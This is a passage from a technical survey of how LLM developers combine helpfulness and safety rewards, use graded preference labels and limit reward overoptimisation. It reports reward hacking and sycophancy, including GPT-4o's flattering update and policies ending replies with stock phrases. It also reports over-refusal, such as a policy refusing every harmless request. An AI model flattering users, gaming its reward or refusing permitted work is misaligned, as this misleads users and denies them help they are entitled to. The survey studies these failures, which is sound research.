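R̃_pr is the preference score and R̃_rule,i is the score for rule i. The tilde means that each score has been whitened so that the model with the wider range of scores doesn't dominate the sum. T is the response's length in tokens, β is a small penalty per token, and γ is a large penalty for badly formatted text.

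When Sparrow chose among several finished responses instead of training on them, it multiplied the scores:

R_rerank = [e^(R_pr) / (e^(R_pr) + e^(avg R_pr))] · (R_rule,1 × … × R_rule,n)^(1/n)

The first factor is the probability that people would prefer the response to one of average quality. The second is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

With 23 rules, both formulas dilute a single violation. A response that scores 0.99 on every rule has a geometric mean of 0.99. If it almost certainly breaks one rule, scoring 0.05 on it, the geometric mean falls only to 0.87 and the ordinary mean to 0.95. The response could make up the difference by being slightly more likeable. Whitening magnifies such gaps in the training reward, but it does not distinguish one serious violation from many trivial ones.

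Even so, the rule reward reduced violations. Policies that Glaese and colleagues trained on preference alone became more popular with raters but broke more rules. Adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts also reduced violations, and combining them with the rule reward worked best. The final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. The team also reduced the memory that separate reward models need by freezing the lower 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and sharing them between the policy and reward models, so that each needed its own copy of only the top 16. Sharing so many layers would be a drawback in an ensemble, whose members need independent errors, but it matters less when each model predicts something different.

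OpenAI has used a sum of this kind in released models. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and add a weighted sum of features:

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

Here p is the prompt and c the response. Most of the features φᵢ are probabilities from a language model that grades simple statements about the response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". The weights wᵢ come from fitting. For each prompt the team generated four responses of known rank, for instance an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one that complies with a dangerous request. It then chose the weights that minimised a hinge loss,

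max(0, 1 + R_tot(p, c_b) − R_tot(p, c_a))

averaged over pairs in which c_a ranks above c_b. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

If the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 0.4 and a judgmental one 0.9, the rules must favour the polite refusal by at least 1.5. With a weight of −2 on "judgmental", and a grader that puts the probability of being judgmental at 0.05 for the polite refusal and 0.95 for the other, the rules favour the polite one by 1.8, which is enough. Fitting the weights against the helpfulness model's own scores keeps the rules' adjustment only as large as that particular model needs.

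Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model on 353 prompts, with members of the team judging the responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on the human comparisons produced the safest policy, but that policy refused many harmless requests. In an earlier run, the policy had refused every harmless request in the evaluation because the comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals. Such gaps are hard to see in a dataset, whereas a list of rules can easily be changed to fix them. Mu and colleagues also added the rules to the reward model that had learned to favour refusals, and the resulting policy wrongly refused requests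 16% less often.

Because the features are probabilities, the reward reflects the grader's uncertainty to a limited extent. If the grader assigns a 50% probability that a refusal is judgmental, the response receives half the penalty. This averages over the two possibilities and deducts nothing extra for uncertainty. A grader can also assign a high probability to a wrong judgment. The smallest grader in the study judged the statements correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest.

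OpenAI reported in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, its announcement of the method, that it had used these rewards in safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. The method is therefore one of the few ways of combining rewards known to have been used in several generations of a commercial product, although the weights in those products are not public.

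### Multiplying the scores

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed both what the safety score measures and how it enters the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that when a model is trained to decide whether to refuse, its decision can depend on how the request is worded. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 gave full technical details when a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge read like an engineering exercise, but refused a reworded version that asked for the same information. Meta's tags have a similar weakness because they also classify the prompt, not the answer.

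The new method, safe-completion, scores the answer. For each safety-related prompt, response i receives

rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. The safety score sᵢ is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and something in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score hᵢ is high if the response does what the user asked. It is also high if the response declines for clear reasons and offers a useful alternative, so the policy can still earn a good reward when it cannot safely comply.

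Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives a reward that changes smoothly, without the jump in Meta's rule. With a helpfulness score of 0.90, raising the safety score from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the reward from 0.09 to 0.18. A safety score of zero also makes the reward zero, however high the helpfulness score is, whereas in a sum a high helpfulness score can make up for it.

The table below applies several rules to the same two answers. One is detailed but risky, with a helpfulness score of 0.90 and a safety score of 0.20. The other is cautious, with scores of 0.50 and 0.95. The weighted sum gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3.

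| Rule | Detailed answer | Cautious answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untagged prompt (before whitening) | 2.20 | 0.00 | Detailed |
| Llama 2, tagged prompt (before whitening) | −1.39 | 2.94 | Cautious |
| Weighted sum | 0.69 | 0.64 | Detailed |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.48 | Cautious |

The reward models agree on every score in this example, so the choice of rule alone settles which answer training encourages.

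None of these rules accounts for how reliable the scores are. A safety model might output 0.5 because a response is clearly borderline or because the model can't distinguish whether the right score is 0 or 1. For a given helpfulness score, the product is the same in both cases. Multiplication also scales any error in the safety score by the helpfulness score. Overrating safety by 0.3 adds 0.27 to the reward of a response with a helpfulness score of 0.90, but only 0.03 if the helpfulness score is 0.10. Among harmful responses, the same safety error therefore raises the reward most for the most helpful ones.

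Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with a reasoning model as judge. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model's responses were safer on prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful ends, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses were also more helpful. The two models' training used different example answers as well as different rewards, so the comparison supports the method as a whole but cannot isolate the effect of multiplying the helpfulness and safety rewards. OpenAI's use of the method in GPT-5 is still the best grade of evidence.

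### Safety as a constraint

All the rules so far fix the balance between helpfulness and safety before training starts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), from Peking University, lets the balance change during training. It trains a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. Annotators ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of fourteen categories.

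The cost model's loss for a pair, in which y_w is now the more harmful response, is

−log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(x, y_l))

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. It leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, which would make a safety limit meaningless. The other two terms fix it by pushing harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

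The policy then has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost under a limit:

maximise J_R = E[R(x, y)], subject to J_C = E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

A larger d demands a lower average cost. To solve this, the method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable strength λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. While the average cost is above the limit λ rises, and once the cost is below it λ falls.

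In effect, each response's score is R − λC, its reward minus λ times its cost. Suppose a harmful but useful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −3. With λ at 0.1, the harmful answer scores 2.8 and the refusal 0.8, so training favours the harmful answer. With λ at 1, they score 1.0 and 3.5, so training favours the refusal. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.5, and the developer doesn't have to find that value by hand.

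But the limit applies only to the average cost. A policy that gives nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 has an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies the limit when d is 0. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every response, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. The method also depends on the cost model being accurate. If the policy finds harmful responses that the cost model scores below zero, the measured cost and λ both fall, which weakens the safety penalty when it should grow.

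Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three successive rounds, collecting new labels in each. Both responses were unsafe in 13,687 of the 31,335 pairs collected in the first round and in 1,973 of the 33,300 collected in the third, even though the later rounds included prompts designed to attack the model. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original, and the adjustable penalty did better than fixed weights. This university research is not evidence that any developer trains a flagship model this way.

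### Adding a third signal

Adding a third reward can upset the balance a developer has set between two others. Meta measured this effect after Llama 2. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will give a response the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which about 0.1% of messages receive. They used it alongside separate helpfulness and safety models, and each of the three scored responses to its own set of prompts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on Love.

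The paper also describes the helpfulness model's training data as very similar to the data used for Llama 3's "primary" reward model, so Meta evidently trained a reward model on preference pairs for Llama 3 too. But the experiment began with a finished Llama 3 chat model, so it is not evidence of how Meta combined rewards in training Llama 3 itself, let alone Llama 4 or Meta's 2026 models.

In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 on the Love reward raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The weights on helpfulness and safety were unchanged, but adding Love at 0.3 brings the total to 1.3, which reduces helpfulness from 70% of the total to 54% and safety from 30% to 23%. The replies also became more effusive,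 and under strong optimisation the policy began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

The Love model particularly conflicted with safety, because users seldom give a refusal a heart, even when refusing is right. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of its training data, with little benefit, and relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

The same kind of problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

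A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal. The primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the developer adds the feedback score with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores higher, at 1.10 to 0.85. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.30 to 1.20. A constraint like the one in *Safe RLHF* could guard against this by holding the average primary reward at its old level while the policy is trained to raise the feedback score.

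OpenAI's checks did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. This account is OpenAI's early assessment, and it does not include an experiment that removes the feedback reward to measure how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy.

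Meta's test suggests that an error estimate on the new signal would not have been enough. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for Love reactions, the Love model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave those reactions. This left little uncertainty to penalise, but training on the Love model still made the chatbot less helpful and less safe by Meta's other measures.

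## Preference labels that record how sure the judge was

Most reward models learn from labels that record only which of two responses was preferred, so the label is the same whether one was far better or the annotator could hardly choose. Developers can record more of the judgment by asking annotators to grade their preference or, if the judge is a language model, by recording the probability it gives each answer. Meta, NVIDIA and Apple have all reported using graded preferences for released models, though each used them differently.

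### How often annotators disagree

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without the screening test used for the first, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. Stricter screening is therefore unlikely to remove the disagreement.

Disagreement among labellers also limits how accurately any reward model can predict held-out labels. If labellers choose independently and agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single label at most about 84% of the time. That figure drops to about 73% if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

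Agreement depends heavily on the pair being compared. For Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Using the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The student annotators who checked *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 86% of harmlessness comparisons but only 70% of helpfulness comparisons.

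A reward model's accuracy varies in the same way. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had annotators grade each preference on four levels, then measured each reward model's accuracy at every level:

| Test | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |

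On near ties, both models do barely better than chance. People also agree less on these pairs, so the labels account for part of the low accuracy. Near ties became much more common as Llama 2-Chat improved, because annotators were increasingly choosing between two good answers.

### Llama 2's margin

To use these grades in the reward model's loss, Meta subtracted a margin m from the difference between the two scores:

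−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins. The larger margins were 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for near ties, and the smaller ones were a third of that size.

In the earlier bread example, the winning answer leads by one point and the plain loss is 0.31. If the annotator called the winner "significantly better", a margin of 3 raises the loss to 2.13. Training then pushes much harder to widen the gap, and the loss returns to 0.31 only when the gap reaches 4.

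The margins improved accuracy only slightly. The helpfulness model's average accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the smaller margins and 62.9% with the larger ones. The larger margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs, but lowered it from 54.5% to 54.3% on near ties. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found similarly small gains when GPT-4 graded the preferences. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on pairs labelled by GPT-4 and by 0.9 points on the test set of Anthropic's public preference data.

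With a margin, the score difference also no longer predicts how often people would choose each answer. Suppose 80% of annotators call A "significantly better" than B, and the other 20% call B "significantly better" than A. The plain loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.39, which correctly predicts that 80% prefer A. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at 4.10, which would predict 98%. Touvron and colleagues observed that margins pushed reward scores towards two extremes, and that larger margins had a stronger effect. They warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes and suggested that future work address calibration.

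### Grades as a filter

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. Annotators still graded each preference on four levels, but Meta now used the grades to choose training pairs. For both the reward model and direct preference optimization, it kept pairs in which one response was "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs of similar responses.

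This removes the noisiest labels, but it also removes the evidence that some pairs are nearly equal. The reward model must still score such responses during training, and a strong policy produces more of them. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to reduce graded preferences to a chosen and a rejected response, and that using preference strength has not become standard.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) combined a filter with a graded loss. Three to five annotators judged most pairs on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, so they could not declare a tie. For each pair, the researchers took the three most similar scores and rounded their average. They excluded the 10% of pairs whose three scores still differed by more than two points. They also excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair with scores of −1, −1 and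 1.

These steps raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the final dataset's consistency therefore comes from leaving out the cases on which people disagreed.

For the remaining 7,118 pairs, the team compared the plain loss, Meta's margin loss and a new scaled loss:

−m · log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference, so a pair with a strong preference counts as if it appeared three times in the data. In the bread example, m = 3 gives a loss of 0.94. If 80% and 20% of annotators hold equally strong opposing views, the best gap stays at 1.39, because both sides have the same m. If the majority's preference is slight and the minority's is strong, the weights become 0.8 and 0.6, and the model learns to predict only a 57% preference for the majority's choice.

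Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Starting point | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama model | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss gave the highest accuracy from both starting points, by about one point. NVIDIA then used a reward model trained with this loss to align Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which it released. This is the strongest kind of evidence that a developer has used preference strength in a reward model's loss, but the paper compares the losses only on reward-model accuracy, not on the quality of the resulting policies.

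For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's next dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the scaled loss and similar filters, and collected about 40,000 pairs through two vendors. One vendor's annotators most often called a response "better", while the other's judgments clustered around a tie. The second vendor handled the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier, but the team also suspects that the vendors trained annotators to give stronger or more hedged judgments. A grade of 2 may therefore mean different things in different parts of a dataset. Grades also measure the size of a difference rather than certainty, since an annotator can be quite sure that one answer is slightly better.

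### Soft labels at Apple

A soft label replaces the verdict "A won" with a target probability p that A is the better response. The loss becomes

−p · log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − (1 − p) · log σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w))

With p = 1, this is the ordinary loss, which always falls as the gap widens. With p below 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(p / (1 − p)), where the predicted probability equals p, so training narrows any wider gap.

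Apple used this loss for the language models behind Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its devices. Its report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), gives the target for each of four grades, from which the best gap follows:

| Annotator's grade | Target p | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
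| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The bread example's gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference for the winner. Training would widen the gap if the annotator had graded the winner "significantly better" and narrow it if the annotator had graded it "negligibly better", whereas a margin can only push the scores further apart.

Apple found that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin loss, but published no figures for the comparison. It chose the targets by hand and did not report checking whether people prefer "significantly better" responses 95% of the time. Apple also asked annotators to grade each response separately for instruction-following, length, truthfulness and harmlessness. Training the reward model to predict these grades as well improved its accuracy.

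Outside Apple, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) provides some support for soft labels. In its experiments, soft labels reduced how much a reward model learned from wrong and ambiguous preferences and improved its performance on normal data. They did not help the model distinguish similar responses, but a margin helped slightly, so the final method combined the two.

Apple's report on its next generation of models (2025) describes "a preference loss function" and separate grades similar to those of the previous version, but doesn't specify whether the labels were still soft. It also describes a new use of label noise, to select prompts for policy training. Apple's graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the preference data, mostly on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. The company trained a second reward model to predict how consistent the labels for a prompt would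 be with judgments of each response's overall helpfulness. It then grouped prompts by meaning and kept those with the highest predicted consistency.

This is close to being uncertainty-aware in the strict sense, because an estimate of label reliability determines which prompts the policy trains on. But the estimate concerns the consistency of human judgments, and the reward for each selected prompt is not adjusted for uncertainty. Apple reports gains over an earlier set of prompts of 4 to 10% on five benchmarks and 1.3 to 2.0% in people's overall satisfaction, though other differences between the two sets may have contributed.

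### Probabilities from a language model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic obtained soft labels without asking people for grades. They replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a language model's. The model was given a conversation, two possible responses and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful response, and answered A or B. If it assigned a probability of 0.45 to A and 0.15 to B, dividing 0.45 by their sum gives a soft label of 0.75 for A.

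Labels that recorded the judge's probabilities led to much better results than hard labels of 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. The probabilities matched the correct answers reasonably well on a set of test questions.

Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered made its choices more accurate, but usually pushed its probabilities too close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning committed to one response. Policies trained on these unclamped labels learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the labels, raising any probability below a lower limit and reducing any above an upper one. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, but the researchers used 40% and 60%, which helped more.

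Clamping reduces the effect of overconfidence without measuring it. Labels of 0.61 and 0.99 both become 0.60, and the target reward gap for any pair is at most 0.41. Clamping is a form of conservative reward use, whereas unclamped soft labels represent the judge's uncertainty about each pair.

The team also wrote sixteen principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Each label therefore reflected a single principle, and the reward model averaged across principles by learning from many similar pairs. If twelve of the sixteen principles favour one kind of response, about three-quarters of the labels will favour it too, and the reward model will learn a moderate preference. Bai and colleagues found the resulting scores "notably more robust" than with one principle throughout, but this was a qualitative judgment. In a different stage, in which a model revised its own harmful answers,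 they measured the effect of adding principles and found no significant change in harmlessness.

Reward hacking continued despite these measures. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or ended most replies to harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The experiments used research models with up to 52 billion parameters, so they are not evidence of how Anthropic trained any released version of Claude.

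### Noise in the labels and errors on new responses

The 80–20 case shows how differently these methods treat the same disagreement. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs, with 80% of the labels strongly favouring one kind of response and 20% strongly favouring the other. The reward model will learn the following preference:

| Method | Best gap | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bare labels | 1.39 | 80% |
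| Margin of 3 | 4.10 | 98% |
| Scaled loss | 1.39 | 80% |
| Soft labels of 0.95 | 1.21 | 77% |
| Labels clamped to 40–60% | 0.24 | 56% |

Bare labels represent the noise accurately here only because many similar pairs have conflicting labels. When a pair has one label and few close neighbours, the reward model can memorise a mistake, as happened with the swapped labels in the WARM experiments. A soft label can express doubt about a single pair, and averaging over principles represents disagreement between standards. Margins and scaled losses instead represent the strength of a preference.

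Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, weight each pair by the estimated reliability of its two answers, arguing that little can be learned from comparing two unreliable answers. They estimate reliability from the probability a language model assigns to an answer, or from how often the model repeats it. Average scores from a GPT-4o judge rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100. An error that the model makes confidently would still receive a high weight.

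None of these methods can detect when a reward model is wrong about an unfamiliar response, because the labels describe only pairs that annotators or judges have seen. In the earlier variance formula, better labels improve the estimate of the noise term, p(1 − p), but do not measure how much p would vary among equally plausible reward models.

Correcting such errors requires labels on the new responses. Touvron and colleagues therefore gathered new comparisons every week, and before starting another round of training they collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat.

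## Limits on how far the reward is optimised

Developers can also leave a reward model's errors in place and limit how far they train the policy against it. They may penalise distance from the starting model, fix the number of training steps, or stop when results on a separate check get worse. These limits involve no estimate of how wrong any score is, so they count as conservative reward use. Several developers have published their exact settings.

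### The rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured what happens as a policy is optimised further against a reward model. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, treating its scores as the truth (the "gold" standard). They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or PPO. Coste and colleagues later used a similar design to test ensembles of reward models.

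The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed at first and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 answers the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the results were smooth enough to fit with two formulas:

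Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constant a sets how fast the gain rises at first, and b sets how fast reward errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 samples, the gain has fallen by a quarter. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

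Larger proxies had a smaller b. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance.

Random error alone would not necessarily produce a fall. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality, with a variance of 4, and independent noise, with a variance of 1, both normally distributed. A response that scores 5 points above average is then about 4 points better than average. The score overstates quality, but a higher score still indicates a better response. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, in which the proxy has learned a rule such as "longer is better" that stops holding outside its training data. Stopping early avoids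 the fall but does not correct the overstated scores before the peak.

Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimisation.

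The gold standard in the OpenAI experiment was itself a reward model, so the curves don't account for cases where labellers' choices differ from what people really want. Gao and colleagues call this the study's main limitation.

### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty, because it had not helped. When they varied the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

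That finding is compatible with experiments in which the penalty looks essential. In Xu and colleagues' summarisation test, ordinary PPO collapsed without a penalty, but that run might have done as well as the penalised one if the researchers had stopped it sooner. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on their hyperparameters. Even with no penalty, PPO still restrains the policy by discouraging each update from moving far from the most recent version.

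A KL limit that suits one method may not suit another. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

### How far a given amount of data can support optimisation

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the number of preference comparisons. In their simplified model, the qualities of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

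σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the bound and risks overoptimisation. The sensible budget therefore grows with log(pM), and ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to it.

The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could achieve grew roughly in line with √(log M), and formulas based on M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, the data could not distinguish √(log M) from log M. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without policy training or human preferences. The results indicate how the budget should grow, but a developer could not derive a PPO setting from them.

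### KL weights in developers' reports

The penalty varies widely between developers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives the penalty for Anthropic's research models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The reports on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 give the penalty for released models.

| Training run | KL weight | Scale of the reward | Penalty for a divergence of 100 |
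|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research models | 0.001 | Raw preference score | 0.1 points |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | Whitened, standard deviation 1 | 1 standard deviation |
| Llama 2-Chat, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | Whitened, standard deviation 1 | 0.5 standard deviations |
| DeepSeek-R1, first reinforcement learning stage | 0.001 | Normalised within groups of 16 | Not comparable, because the reference model changes |

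The effect of a KL weight depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by that number. In Anthropic's runs, a divergence of 100 offset a reward gain of only 0.1 points, enough to raise a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. Bai, Jones and colleagues thought the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Touvron and colleagues, whose penalty was much heavier relative to the reward, found it useful for stability and for reducing reward hacking, but they give no figures for training without it.

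DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm usually adds the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, as Lambert explains. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the measured distance to zero, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can move in total.

For a later model, DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength differed between domains. For some, such as mathematics, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) recommends a weak penalty and says that "even omitting it entirely can yield improved performance". In mathematics, the reward can come from a known answer, so a policy that moves a long way has fewer reward errors to exploit. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) sets the penalty to zero to simplify optimisation, following three other papers from that year.

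### Early stopping and held-out reward models

Meta trained each Llama 2-Chat model with PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Each iteration used 512 responses, so a run covered about 100,000 to 205,000.

A stopping rule depends on a reliable evaluation of the policy. If the reward model that trains the policy also judges it, the score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. Touvron and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. As a safeguard, they also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on a range of public preference datasets. They saw no divergence between the two reward models and suggest that their frequent model updates may have prevented it.

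This monitor was only partly independent, because Meta had trained its own reward models partly on public preference data. Meta also had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and their ratings broadly matched the reward models' scores. In each new round of data collection, annotators compared the new policy with the previous one, which tested for regressions at no extra cost.

In the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, Bai, Jones and colleagues split the comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the policy with one model and scored it with the other, using reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but the second model's score later fell below the first's. Larger reward models were more robust.

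A gap between the two reward models' scores is a sign that the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to one half of the data. A bias shared by all the labellers would raise both scores together, so the gap would not reveal it, and the Anthropic team cautions that the two models may fail in the same way. Another drawback of the split is that each reward model learns from only half the comparisons.

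### Fresh preference data

After stopping, a developer can collect labels on the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and start again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same throughout, the total gain is

R(d) = d(a − b · log d + b · log k)

Splitting the training into k rounds therefore adds b · d · log k. Going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen. Refreshing the data does not reduce the exaggeration that comes from random noise. The formula must also fail once the rounds become short enough.

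Bai, Jones and colleagues tested whether refreshing the comparison data helps when the amount of data stays the same. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their initial model. They trained another using the same number of comparisons, split equally between responses from the initial model, from best-of-n selection and from RLHF policies updated roughly weekly. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. But the better responses were harder to tell apart. Their final reward model predicted 74% of labels correctly on responses from the initial model, but only 67% on responses from the RLHF policies.

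Meta used weekly labels to train five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues trained the third version only on samples from the second, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. They corrected this by including the best samples from all earlier versions when training later ones.

### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

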